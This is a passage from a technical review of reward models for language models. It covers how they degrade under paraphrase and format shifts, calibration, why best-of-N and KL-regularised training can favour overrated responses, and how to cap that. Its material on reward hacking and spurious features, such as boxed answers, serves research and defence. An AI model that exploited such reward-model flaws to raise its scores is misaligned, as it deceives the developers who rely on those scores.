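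Swapping the answer formats exposed a weakness in the benchmark. In the original maths pairs, the right solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. A reward model can therefore seem to recognise correct mathematics when it is partly recognising boxes, much as the hip fracture model had learned about scanners. Part of the reward model's original accuracy depended on this formatting clue, which would be absent in ordinary use.

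The misleading comments and extra code are deliberately hostile, and users would rarely write them. The drop after paraphrasing matters more in practice, although some of it may come from errors in the paraphrases, which a language model wrote and the researchers checked for unchanged meaning only on a small scale. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in reward models that score each response separately and in generative ones, which read both responses together, even though *GRAM* (2025) found that the generative type generalises better to new data.

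Some changes barely affected accuracy but changed the raw scores drastically. This is the closest parallel to a clinical model whose predicted risks drift while its ranking of patients stays the same. Accuracy can also hide changes in the ranking, because a reward model may keep picking the best response and still reorder the others. *RMGAP* therefore checks whether a model ranks four responses in the same order when the prompt is paraphrased.

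Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between them. Across all the changes, the average loss of accuracy on ordinary conversations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. On mathematics and code it fell from 20.7 to 15.8, although the model had seen only paraphrases in training. Accuracy on unchanged conversations dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. The penalty acts on absolute scores, but it also made the ranking more stable. This may not hold for reward models trained on comparisons, because this one learned from ratings of single responses, which fix the level of its scores.

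### Studies that measure both accuracy and calibration

Few recent studies measure both accuracy and calibration when the same reward model is tested on new pairs. *RewardUQ*, which comes fairly close, chose training settings that kept the ECE at or below 5% on UltraFeedback, then tested the models on RewardBench, where the ECE was typically below 10%. Calibration may have worsened slightly, but the results do not show how much accuracy changed.

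Other papers report accuracy and calibration without testing a shift. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares three models on the same data, RewardBench. Their accuracies are 70%, 81% and 91%, and their ECEs are 27%, 11% and 5%, respectively. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3% on half of a benchmark, but the researchers had fitted the conversion from scores to probabilities on the other half.

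More evidence exists for AI judges that estimate the probability that a single answer is correct. The share of correct answers can change, so the prevalence problem in clinical risk models also applies to these judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested thirteen judges in eight domains, including school mathematics, programming and summaries. For eight of the judges, the mean squared error of the probabilities ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 and averaged 0.414, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

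Afrin and Shihab show that the average calibration error is at least the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of correct answers. If a judge predicts 80% on average in a domain where 50% of answers are correct, its average calibration error is at least 30 percentage points. But when they applied a correction fitted in one domain to another, the remaining error was only weakly correlated with the change in the share of correct answers (correlation 0.25, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). That share was probably not the only thing that changed between domains, though the estimates are noisy because each domain had only 24 test answers.

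Process reward models estimate whether a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they tend to overestimate the chances of weaker language models, because they do not account for which model will finish the solution. EuroSCORE's probabilities similarly became too high when care improved.

Calibration sometimes holds on new answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average score stayed within about 0.06 of the true share of correct answers while the policy was learning.

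### Does the order or the probability fail first?

Limited evidence suggests that reward models often start to rank more pairs of responses wrongly, which then makes their probabilities wrong. If a model makes more mistakes on new responses, it stays calibrated only if the gaps between its scores shrink by the right amount. With translated or slightly damaged summaries, the gaps did not shrink enough. EuroSCORE, by contrast, kept ranking patients well while its predicted risks became too high.

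In theory, probabilities can also become miscalibrated while the ranking stays the same, if the score gaps between responses grow or shrink without changing sign. The translated texts are a mild example because ECE changed more than accuracy did, but ECE improved, and the result comes from one small model that was badly calibrated to begin with. Studies of larger and newer reward models mostly measure only accuracy, so they can show that the ranking got worse but not whether the probabilities had become miscalibrated earlier.

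The difference also affects how much recalibration helps. Multiplying EuroSCORE's predicted odds by a constant would correct most of its error without changing its ranking, which was already good. For the translated summaries, shrinking every score gap by the same factor could lower average confidence to 65.7%, matching accuracy, but the reward model would still choose the wrong summary in about a third of the pairs.

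## What happens to the ranking when the highest-scoring of many responses is chosen?

Best-of-N uses the same kinds of prompts and responses as before, so a typical response is no more unusual for the reward model. But with best-of-64, the chosen response comes from the top-scoring 1% of the language model's possible responses 47% of the time. Pairwise accuracy gives pairs from the middle of the ranking as much weight as pairs from the top, so it can miss a fault at the top that affects nearly half of the choices.

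In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect of choosing the highest-scoring response to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Similarly, a response may get the highest score because the reward model greatly overestimated its quality.

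### Quality at each rank

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with a single curve, the quality-by-rank curve Q(u). A response's rank u is the share of the language model's responses to the same prompt that get a lower score from the reward model, so u = 0.9 means the 90th percentile. Q(u) is the average true quality of the responses at that rank, for example the share that are correct. For a good reward model, Q(u) rises with u.

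If no scores tie, the ranks of randomly drawn responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response at rank u wins if the other N − 1 responses all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the density of the winner's rank is N × u^(N−1). Averaging Q over this density gives the expected quality of the winner:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

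When N = 1, the density is flat and V is the average quality of all responses. As N grows, the density shifts towards the highest ranks, and the winner's average rank rises as N / (N + 1).

The formula does not use the scores themselves, so drift that preserves their order does not change the result, even if the drift differs from prompt to prompt.

The formula also shows when a larger N can do damage. An extra response replaces the current winner only if it ranks higher. If quality never falls as rank rises, the replacement is at least as good on average, so V(N) can fall only if Q turns down somewhere. The exact gain from one more response is

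V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u).

Here u^N is the chance that the first N responses all rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the next one ranks above it. Their product is largest at u = N / (N + 1). The effect of going from 4 responses to 5 therefore depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the 80th percentile, and the effect of going from 99 to 100 on the slope near the 99th.

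Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turns than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first N where another response brings no gain. A broader theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, who used the same set-up a year earlier, does not hold in general. It states that V(N) has at most one turn for any bounded true quality. Suppose quality is 0.4 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.8 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.5 up to the 99.9th, and 0.8 above that. V(N) then turns twice, rising from 0.57 at N = 1 to 0.67 at N = 4, falling to 0.52 around N = 45, and rising again to 0.69 by N = 1,000.

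### A fault in the top 1%

Suppose Q(u) = 0.5 + 0.4u up to the 99th percentile, and every response above it is worthless, with a quality of 0.

| N | Winner comes from the top 1% | Expected quality | Expected quality without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.90 |

When the highest-scoring of N responses is chosen, quality peaks at N = 6, and from N = 25 onwards the user would be better off with a random response. A benchmark could easily miss this fault, because only 2% of random pairs include a response from the faulty top of the ranking. The share is about 3% if quality is the chance of being correct and the benchmark uses only pairs of one correct and one wrong response.

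Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top share δ of responses can change V(N) by at most the range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)^N, a factor of about Nδ when δ is small. A fault in the top thousandth has almost no effect at N = 10 but dominates at N = 5,000. So testing with up to 32 responses per prompt cannot prove that best-of-1,000 is safe.

### Why very high scores can mislead

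A response can get a very high score because it is good or because the reward model made a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of all answers are right, with a true quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. The score is the quality plus a random error that does not depend on it. To reach a score of 5, a right answer needs an error of 4 and a wrong answer needs an error of 5. If p is the density of the errors,

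odds that the answer is right = p(s − 1) / p(s), where s is the score.

The table shows this for three kinds of error. Gaussian errors follow the normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. Laplace errors, with a scale of 1, become rarer more slowly as their size increases. Errors from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom are heavy-tailed, so very large errors are fairly common.

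| Score | Right, if errors are Gaussian | Right, if errors are Laplace | Right, if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a high score is strong evidence of a right answer. Best-of-N keeps improving, although each further gain takes many more responses than the last. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, so quality levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of a right answer. Quality then returns to the average as N grows, so if some N does better than a random choice, some N must be best. Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for any bounded true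 quality. They also prove that if even a small fraction of otherwise Gaussian errors is heavy-tailed, quality eventually returns to the average.

Best-of-N can do worse than a random choice if the reward model's errors are largest on bad responses. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. The right answer outscores the wrong one in 67% of pairs. Among answers that score 2, 67% are right, but the share falls to 14% at a score of 4 and below one in a thousand at a score of 6, because wrong answers reach such high scores far more often. As N grows, the probability that best-of-N picks a wrong answer therefore approaches 1.

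Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with N up to 512. True quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of 0. With the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, quality rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation between score and quality. A better reward model, meaning one with a higher correlation, only delayed and reduced the fall. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. With slightly heavy tails (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at N = 512, but in theory it must eventually fall.

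Gaussian errors that were largest on bad responses made the quality of the chosen response fall in four of six settings. In one of these, the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell by 0.60 as the number of responses (N) rose from 32 to 512. In the worst setting, quality fell by 1.94. That is more than the difference between the average and the best possible quality, so the final choices were worse than random.

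### How often real reward models fail at the top

In a simulation, researchers choose how heavy-tailed the errors are. To see what happens in practice, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection of responses that can be checked for correctness. It has 32 responses to each prompt, from four language models, and covers five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. They tested 13 reward models on each task, 65 combinations in all, and compared the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the average response.

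In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were right at least as often as the average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four compared with average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
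| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

None of these six reward models ranked programs much better than guessing, and four ranked them worse. They therefore do not reproduce the simulated failure, in which a ranking was good overall but bad at the top. Measuring ordinary rank accuracy would have clearly exposed the problem in all six. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise and fall, and four of the models made results worse as soon as N exceeded 1. Large size did not prevent failure, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

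The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four were right 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but about 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did better than average with some language models and worse with others. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation, but less likely to include examples or tests. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

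In a second experiment, which went up to N = 256, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and format, only the Tulu reward model on MATH-500 without the questions showed a statistically clear fall. Gui and colleagues then tried two more formats to find out why.

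| What Tulu was given | Rank accuracy | Top 1% compared with average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

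The likely cause of the failure is the unfamiliar layout of the answer-only format, which put the answer in place of the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The missing question does not explain the failure, because Tulu did nearly as well with a placeholder as with the real question. If the layout is the cause, an ordinary distribution shift damaged the ranking, and a larger N made the damage worse. The top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest and contained fewer equations, so the effect of polish seen in the Python programs did not recur here.

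### Predicting the failure and capping N

A developer who has labelled responses can measure the top of the curve and limit N where it turns down. Gui and colleagues tested such a limit by splitting the prompts for each combination in half. If the top four responses were worse than average in one half, they chose the N from 1 to 32 that worked best in that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then swapped the halves.

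Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). In the six combinations with a bad top, the gain was 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.8), and in four of the six it remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Much of the gain came from hardly using the reward model, because a cap of 1 means picking a response at random.

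A softer rule, which gives every response some chance of being picked but favors higher-ranked ones, did about as well. The developer tunes how strongly rank counts. The rule gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six bad combinations.

Measuring the top of the ranking was little better than measuring all of it. Splitting each of the 65 combinations in half gave 130 tests, and in nine of them the best N from one half clearly improved results in the other. The quality of the top four predicted these nine tests with a c-statistic of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary rank accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so there may be no difference. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only nine positive cases.

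For these reward models, rank accuracy on the right task gave good enough warning of failure. In theory it can miss failures, but those in PPE happened where the whole ranking was poor. Measuring the top of the ranking also suggests how many responses (N) to choose from, which rank accuracy alone cannot do. A measure that used only the spread of the highest scores, without any labels, had a c-statistic of 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

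### Other ways to limit the damage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, approach the same problem through the size of the reward model's errors. If quality lies between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most roughly

C / N + √N × ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is large if the language model rarely writes the responses that the comparison policy favours. ε is the root mean square difference between the reward scores and true quality, over all the language model's responses. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the N. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a rare response up to N times as likely as before. An ε of 0.05 sounds small, but if all the error sits in 1% of responses, each of those scores is off by 0.5. At N = 100, those responses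 can win most of the time. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow with √N.

The bound can also give a false alarm, because ε depends on absolute scores and a harmless drift in their level makes it huge.

Their experiments compared best-of-8,192 with a more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism. It picks responses with probability proportional to how far their scores exceed a cutoff, so an extreme score brings only a limited advantage. They prove that the quality of its responses stays above a fixed minimum however large N becomes. The results here are for Mistral-7B, a language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each figure is the change relative to Mistral's accuracy without selection.

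| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% |

Best-of-N hurt performance only with the weakest reward model. With ArmoRM, the strongest on this task, selecting more cautiously lost part of the gain. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one, so a larger N could only help.

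Khalaf and colleagues instead tune the strength of selection. Their method, HedgeTune, converts scores to ranks and uses a sample of responses with known true quality to find the point where further selection stops helping. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality in only the top 5%. From about N = 50, a well-tuned soft choice achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also used noisy labels to train small reward models to imitate a larger one. In some runs, the larger model's score rose and then fell as N grew. In others, the small model's scores were misleading from the start, and the best policy was to ignore them.

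HedgeTune and the cap both need true quality labels. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) aims to avoid this requirement by adjusting the level of caution for each prompt. If many responses score close to the maximum, the method behaves like InferenceTimePessimism. If high scores are rare, it favors the highest-scoring responses more strongly, since a rare high score may indicate a response that really is better. The paper calls the first case heavy-tailed, which describes the distribution of scores, not errors. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024, the method was more accurate than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline that best-of-N shows at larger N.

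The poor result for score spread in PPE is a reason for doubt, because the same pattern of scores can occur whether the top responses are good or bad. It is not a direct refutation, since Hsu and colleagues measure the shape of the scores differently, and Gui and colleagues could not run the method on PPE, where the scores have no known maximum. More cautious methods also lose some of best-of-N's immunity to drift. InferenceTimePessimism makes different choices if the spread of the scores changes, and Best-of-Tails is also sensitive to their level.

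## What happens to the ranking when a model is trained to raise its scores?

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, but training a policy against a reward model has no such limit. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights responses by e^(score / τ). At τ = 0.05, a score lead of 0.69 multiplies a response's relative probability by about a million, so a response that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts can become as common as its usual answer.

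### How a rare response takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. Each response's quality is the chance that it is acceptable. Its score is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward.

| Response | Share under the reference policy | Quality | Score |
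|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks A and B correctly but gives its highest score to C, the worst of the three. This hardly matters at first because C is rare. The next table shows the results of the reweighting formula at decreasing values of τ, where a smaller τ means stronger training. The last column covers pairs of different responses drawn from the policy itself.

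| τ | A | B | C | Average score | Average quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0% |

Quality first rises because A replaces B. It then falls because C replaces A, approaching 0.4 as τ goes to zero. The average score rises throughout, so it does not show the fall in quality.

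Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving τ, so a developer who kept τ at 0.01 after the scores doubled would get the policy in the last row, with a quality of 0.55 instead of 0.78.

The reward model is the same in every row. It ranks A above B throughout, and it misranks only pairs that it already misranked at the start. Its accuracy collapses because the pair it ranks correctly, A and B, becomes rare. In clinical terms this is a case-mix shift, but here the model's own scores cause it.

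For the optimal policy, as 1/τ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality among the responses the policy currently writes. Further training therefore raises quality as long as the higher-scoring responses are better on the whole. Pairs with large gaps count for more, so quality is still near its peak at τ = 0.04, even though only 30% of pairs are in the right order. The reward model scores A 0.14 above B, but C only 0.02 above A.

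### Similar responses or real mistakes

Accuracy on the policy's own responses can fall for two reasons, and only one of them is a fault in the ranking.

The harmless reason for a drop in ranking accuracy is that training can leave the policy producing responses that are all about equally good. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model is then right less often, as it is with harder pairs from a new language model. It ranks a pair correctly 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

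*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which quality depends on one hidden feature of the response. When the policy optimises true quality and τ is small, the standard deviation of quality among its responses is at most about 0.7τ. At τ = 0.1, most pairs of responses would differ in quality by less than 0.1. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model would agree with them about which response is better only about 52% of the time.

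The harmful reason is that training can raise the share of the policy's responses that the reward model overrates, like C. The policy's higher-scoring responses may then be worse than its lower-scoring ones.

Similarity between responses can lower accuracy to 50% but not below it, so accuracy clearly below 50% points to real mistakes, provided that ties don't count as errors. Above 50%, researchers can compare accuracy with average confidence, as they can for new prompts, but this works only if the reward model is still calibrated on the policy's responses.

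The trend in true quality is more informative. Quality levels off if the responses merely become similar, but if it falls, the covariance must be negative, so the order has reversed overall. This inference is exact for the optimal policy at each τ, but a real training run can also lose quality because the training is unstable.

### True quality rises and then falls

In a 2022 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, as *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Later work found the same rise and fall in policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Similarity among responses cannot explain a decline, so the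 learned rankings had probably reversed on the policy's own responses.

The square root itself has a simple explanation. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, training raises average quality by

correlation of score and quality × standard deviation of quality × √(2 × KL divergence).

In this case, training shifts the averages but does not change the spread of quality or its correlation with the score, so ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses stays the same however far training goes. The later decline must come from a different kind of error, such as the heavy-tailed errors that also degrade best-of-N.

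Gao and his co-authors varied the number of comparisons as well, but found no clear law for it. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a model in which the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no policy can beat the reference policy by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

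where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root law again. The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the formula limits how far the best of that many random draws can exceed the average.

Developers can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the limit. With M comparisons, they can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, rank the whole set, and pick the best one that suits the prompt. They should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of M, because going further does not raise the limit.

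Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It compared 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and all 300,000 of these comparisons. A language model then wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers reweighted these by e^(score / τ), increasing the pressure step by step. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any step. The table shows how well four curves fit the growth of this peak, measured by R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

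| Reward model | Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion parameters | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in about a third of pairs. Best-of-N gave similar fits. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest reward model with noisy labels, ln M fits slightly better. Growth is slow either way, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

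In a real training run, a response too rare to appear among the 8,192 responses could come to dominate the model's output. The experiment could not capture this risk because the researchers reweighted existing ones instead of training a policy.

### Mistakes among the best responses

More comparisons help little if they all concern mediocre responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much errors matter at each point of the ranking. They assume that scores and true quality are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's score equals its rank u. In terms of the quality-by-rank curve Q(u), the average quality after training is

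∫ Q(u) × e^(u/τ) du / (τ × (e^(1/τ) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1.

This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, but with a different weight for each rank. At τ = 0.1, the top tenth of the ranking gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

One faulty reward model might reverse the order of responses within the bottom half, while another reverses it within the top half. Both would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, but the formula gives very different results for them.

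| τ | KL divergence | Quality with a perfect ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The policy ends up almost as good as with a perfect ranking when the bottom half is reversed. If the top half is reversed instead, the policy improves at first and then loses nearly everything it gained. Zhang and colleagues find that at moderate KL divergence, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly can come close to the best possible result.

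They then tried to improve the top of the ranking in practice, using rubrics as the reward. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, which is a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model checked which criteria a response met. GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing pairs of responses from other language models and adding criteria that distinguished them. The pairs came either from a good model or from better ones, which the paper calls great. GPT-4.1 also judged the final results, so any errors came from the rubrics and not from different preferences between raters.

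| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on weaker responses | Accuracy on stronger responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |

The win rate is measured on general prompts against a stronger version of the starting model. It rose with accuracy on the stronger responses, except in the last row, where accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on the weaker responses changed less and matched the win rates less closely.

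Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two good answers often meet the same criteria, so the figures below 50% do not show that the rubrics ranked strong responses backwards. Longer training runs on health and finance questions are better evidence of real mistakes. Win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined using only one pair. With rubrics refined using four great and diverse pairs, the decline came only late in training.

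### How much the errors can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put an upper limit on the damage. They start from the reward model's root mean square error on the kind of responses in its training data. On the policy's responses, the average error is at most this figure times

C = √(average of (new probability / old probability)²),

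where the average runs over the old distribution. C is 1 if nothing has changed. If the prompts change too, C is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and one for the policy.

In Gans's example, C is about 1.4 at τ = 0.04 and 4.9 at τ = 0.005. Once a constant offset is removed from the scores, the root mean square error under the reference policy is 0.10, so the average error at τ = 0.005 could be as large as 4.9 × 0.10 = 0.49. It is actually 0.27, because the average score rose by 0.08 while average quality fell by 0.19.

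Like the bound for best-of-N, this limit depends on the level of the scores, so a harmless constant offset can make it too large to be useful. Higuchi and colleagues give a limit on the loss of quality that ignores such offsets. Their limit multiplies the remaining error by 1/τ and by a measure of how poorly the training data cover the policy's responses.

Their result also shows why the right amount of training depends on the data. In their setting, if quality has an ordinary smooth peak, halving τ without raising the part of the limit due to sampling error requires about 45 times as many labelled responses, before counting any loss of coverage. A developer with few labels should therefore stop at a higher τ than one with many. Both theories describe the worst that could happen, and real losses may be much smaller.

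### Does a benchmark predict the result of training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, before training a policy on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of that training. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different share of the labels reversed, and used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They then optimised a policy for each model and measured how much of the possible gain in gold score each policy achieved.

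Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of PPO. In a further test with five responses per prompt, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy but only 0.17 and 0.06 for expected calibration error. How well a reward model ordered responses therefore predicted the outcome far better than its calibration did. However, they used no KL penalty in PPO, which made the spread of the scores less important than usual.

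For best-of-N, the most useful test pairs had a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they had a very good response and a middling one, which fits the calculations in *Chasing the Tail*. Paraphrasing more of the benchmark's prompts, so that they differed from the training prompts, steadily weakened the prediction for PPO.

Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. If errors were independent of quality and both followed normal distributions, accuracy would determine how much of each extra point of score reflects better quality. The share would be cos²(π × accuracy), which is about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, half at 75% and 90% at 90%. Some actual results were far from this pattern. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell even under strong selection, while with another it fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

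Malik and colleagues ran a similar test with their newer benchmark. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They also trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of comparisons averaged 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher benchmark ranking within that range brought no visible benefit.

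Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The different language model did more harm, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

Malik and colleagues did not measure how well the mismatched models ranked the policy's own responses. The models may have ranked these less accurately, or given them scores that varied too little for training to make progress. In either case, developers can learn little about a reward model from its score on a fixed set of responses until they know which policy it will train.

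### The case for moderate training

A little training is safe if the reference policy's higher-scoring responses are better on the whole, which is a fairly weak condition. Developers can check this by sampling responses and asking raters to compare them. Because the policy starts out writing the same responses as the reference policy, the first steps towards the optimal policy then raise quality, however badly the reward model judges more unusual responses. In Gans's example, the reward model gives its top score to the worst response, and quality still rises from 0.74 to 0.86 before it falls. The PPO results are also encouraging, since many imperfect reward models improved the policy by about six points. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their figures describe training that stopped at a good time.

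That moment is hard to find. In Gans's example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.6 and is back at its starting value by 1.1, but with the bottom half of the ranking reversed, quality is still rising at 2.9. The KL divergence alone does not show whether the ranking still works. Checking that requires new comparisons of the policy's own responses.

Moderate training also makes it easier to adapt when raters' standards change. Gans proves that if developers train hard for one set of priorities and users later have another, the policy's responses are worse than the best one that could be chosen afterwards from everything the reference policy can write. If raters in the three-response example came to prefer B, the policy at τ = 0.04 would still write it about 3% of the time, so best-of-100 with a new reward model would have a 94% chance of including it. At τ = 0.01, the policy writes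 B less than once in a million attempts.

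## How can drift be found and repaired when no outcome is observed?

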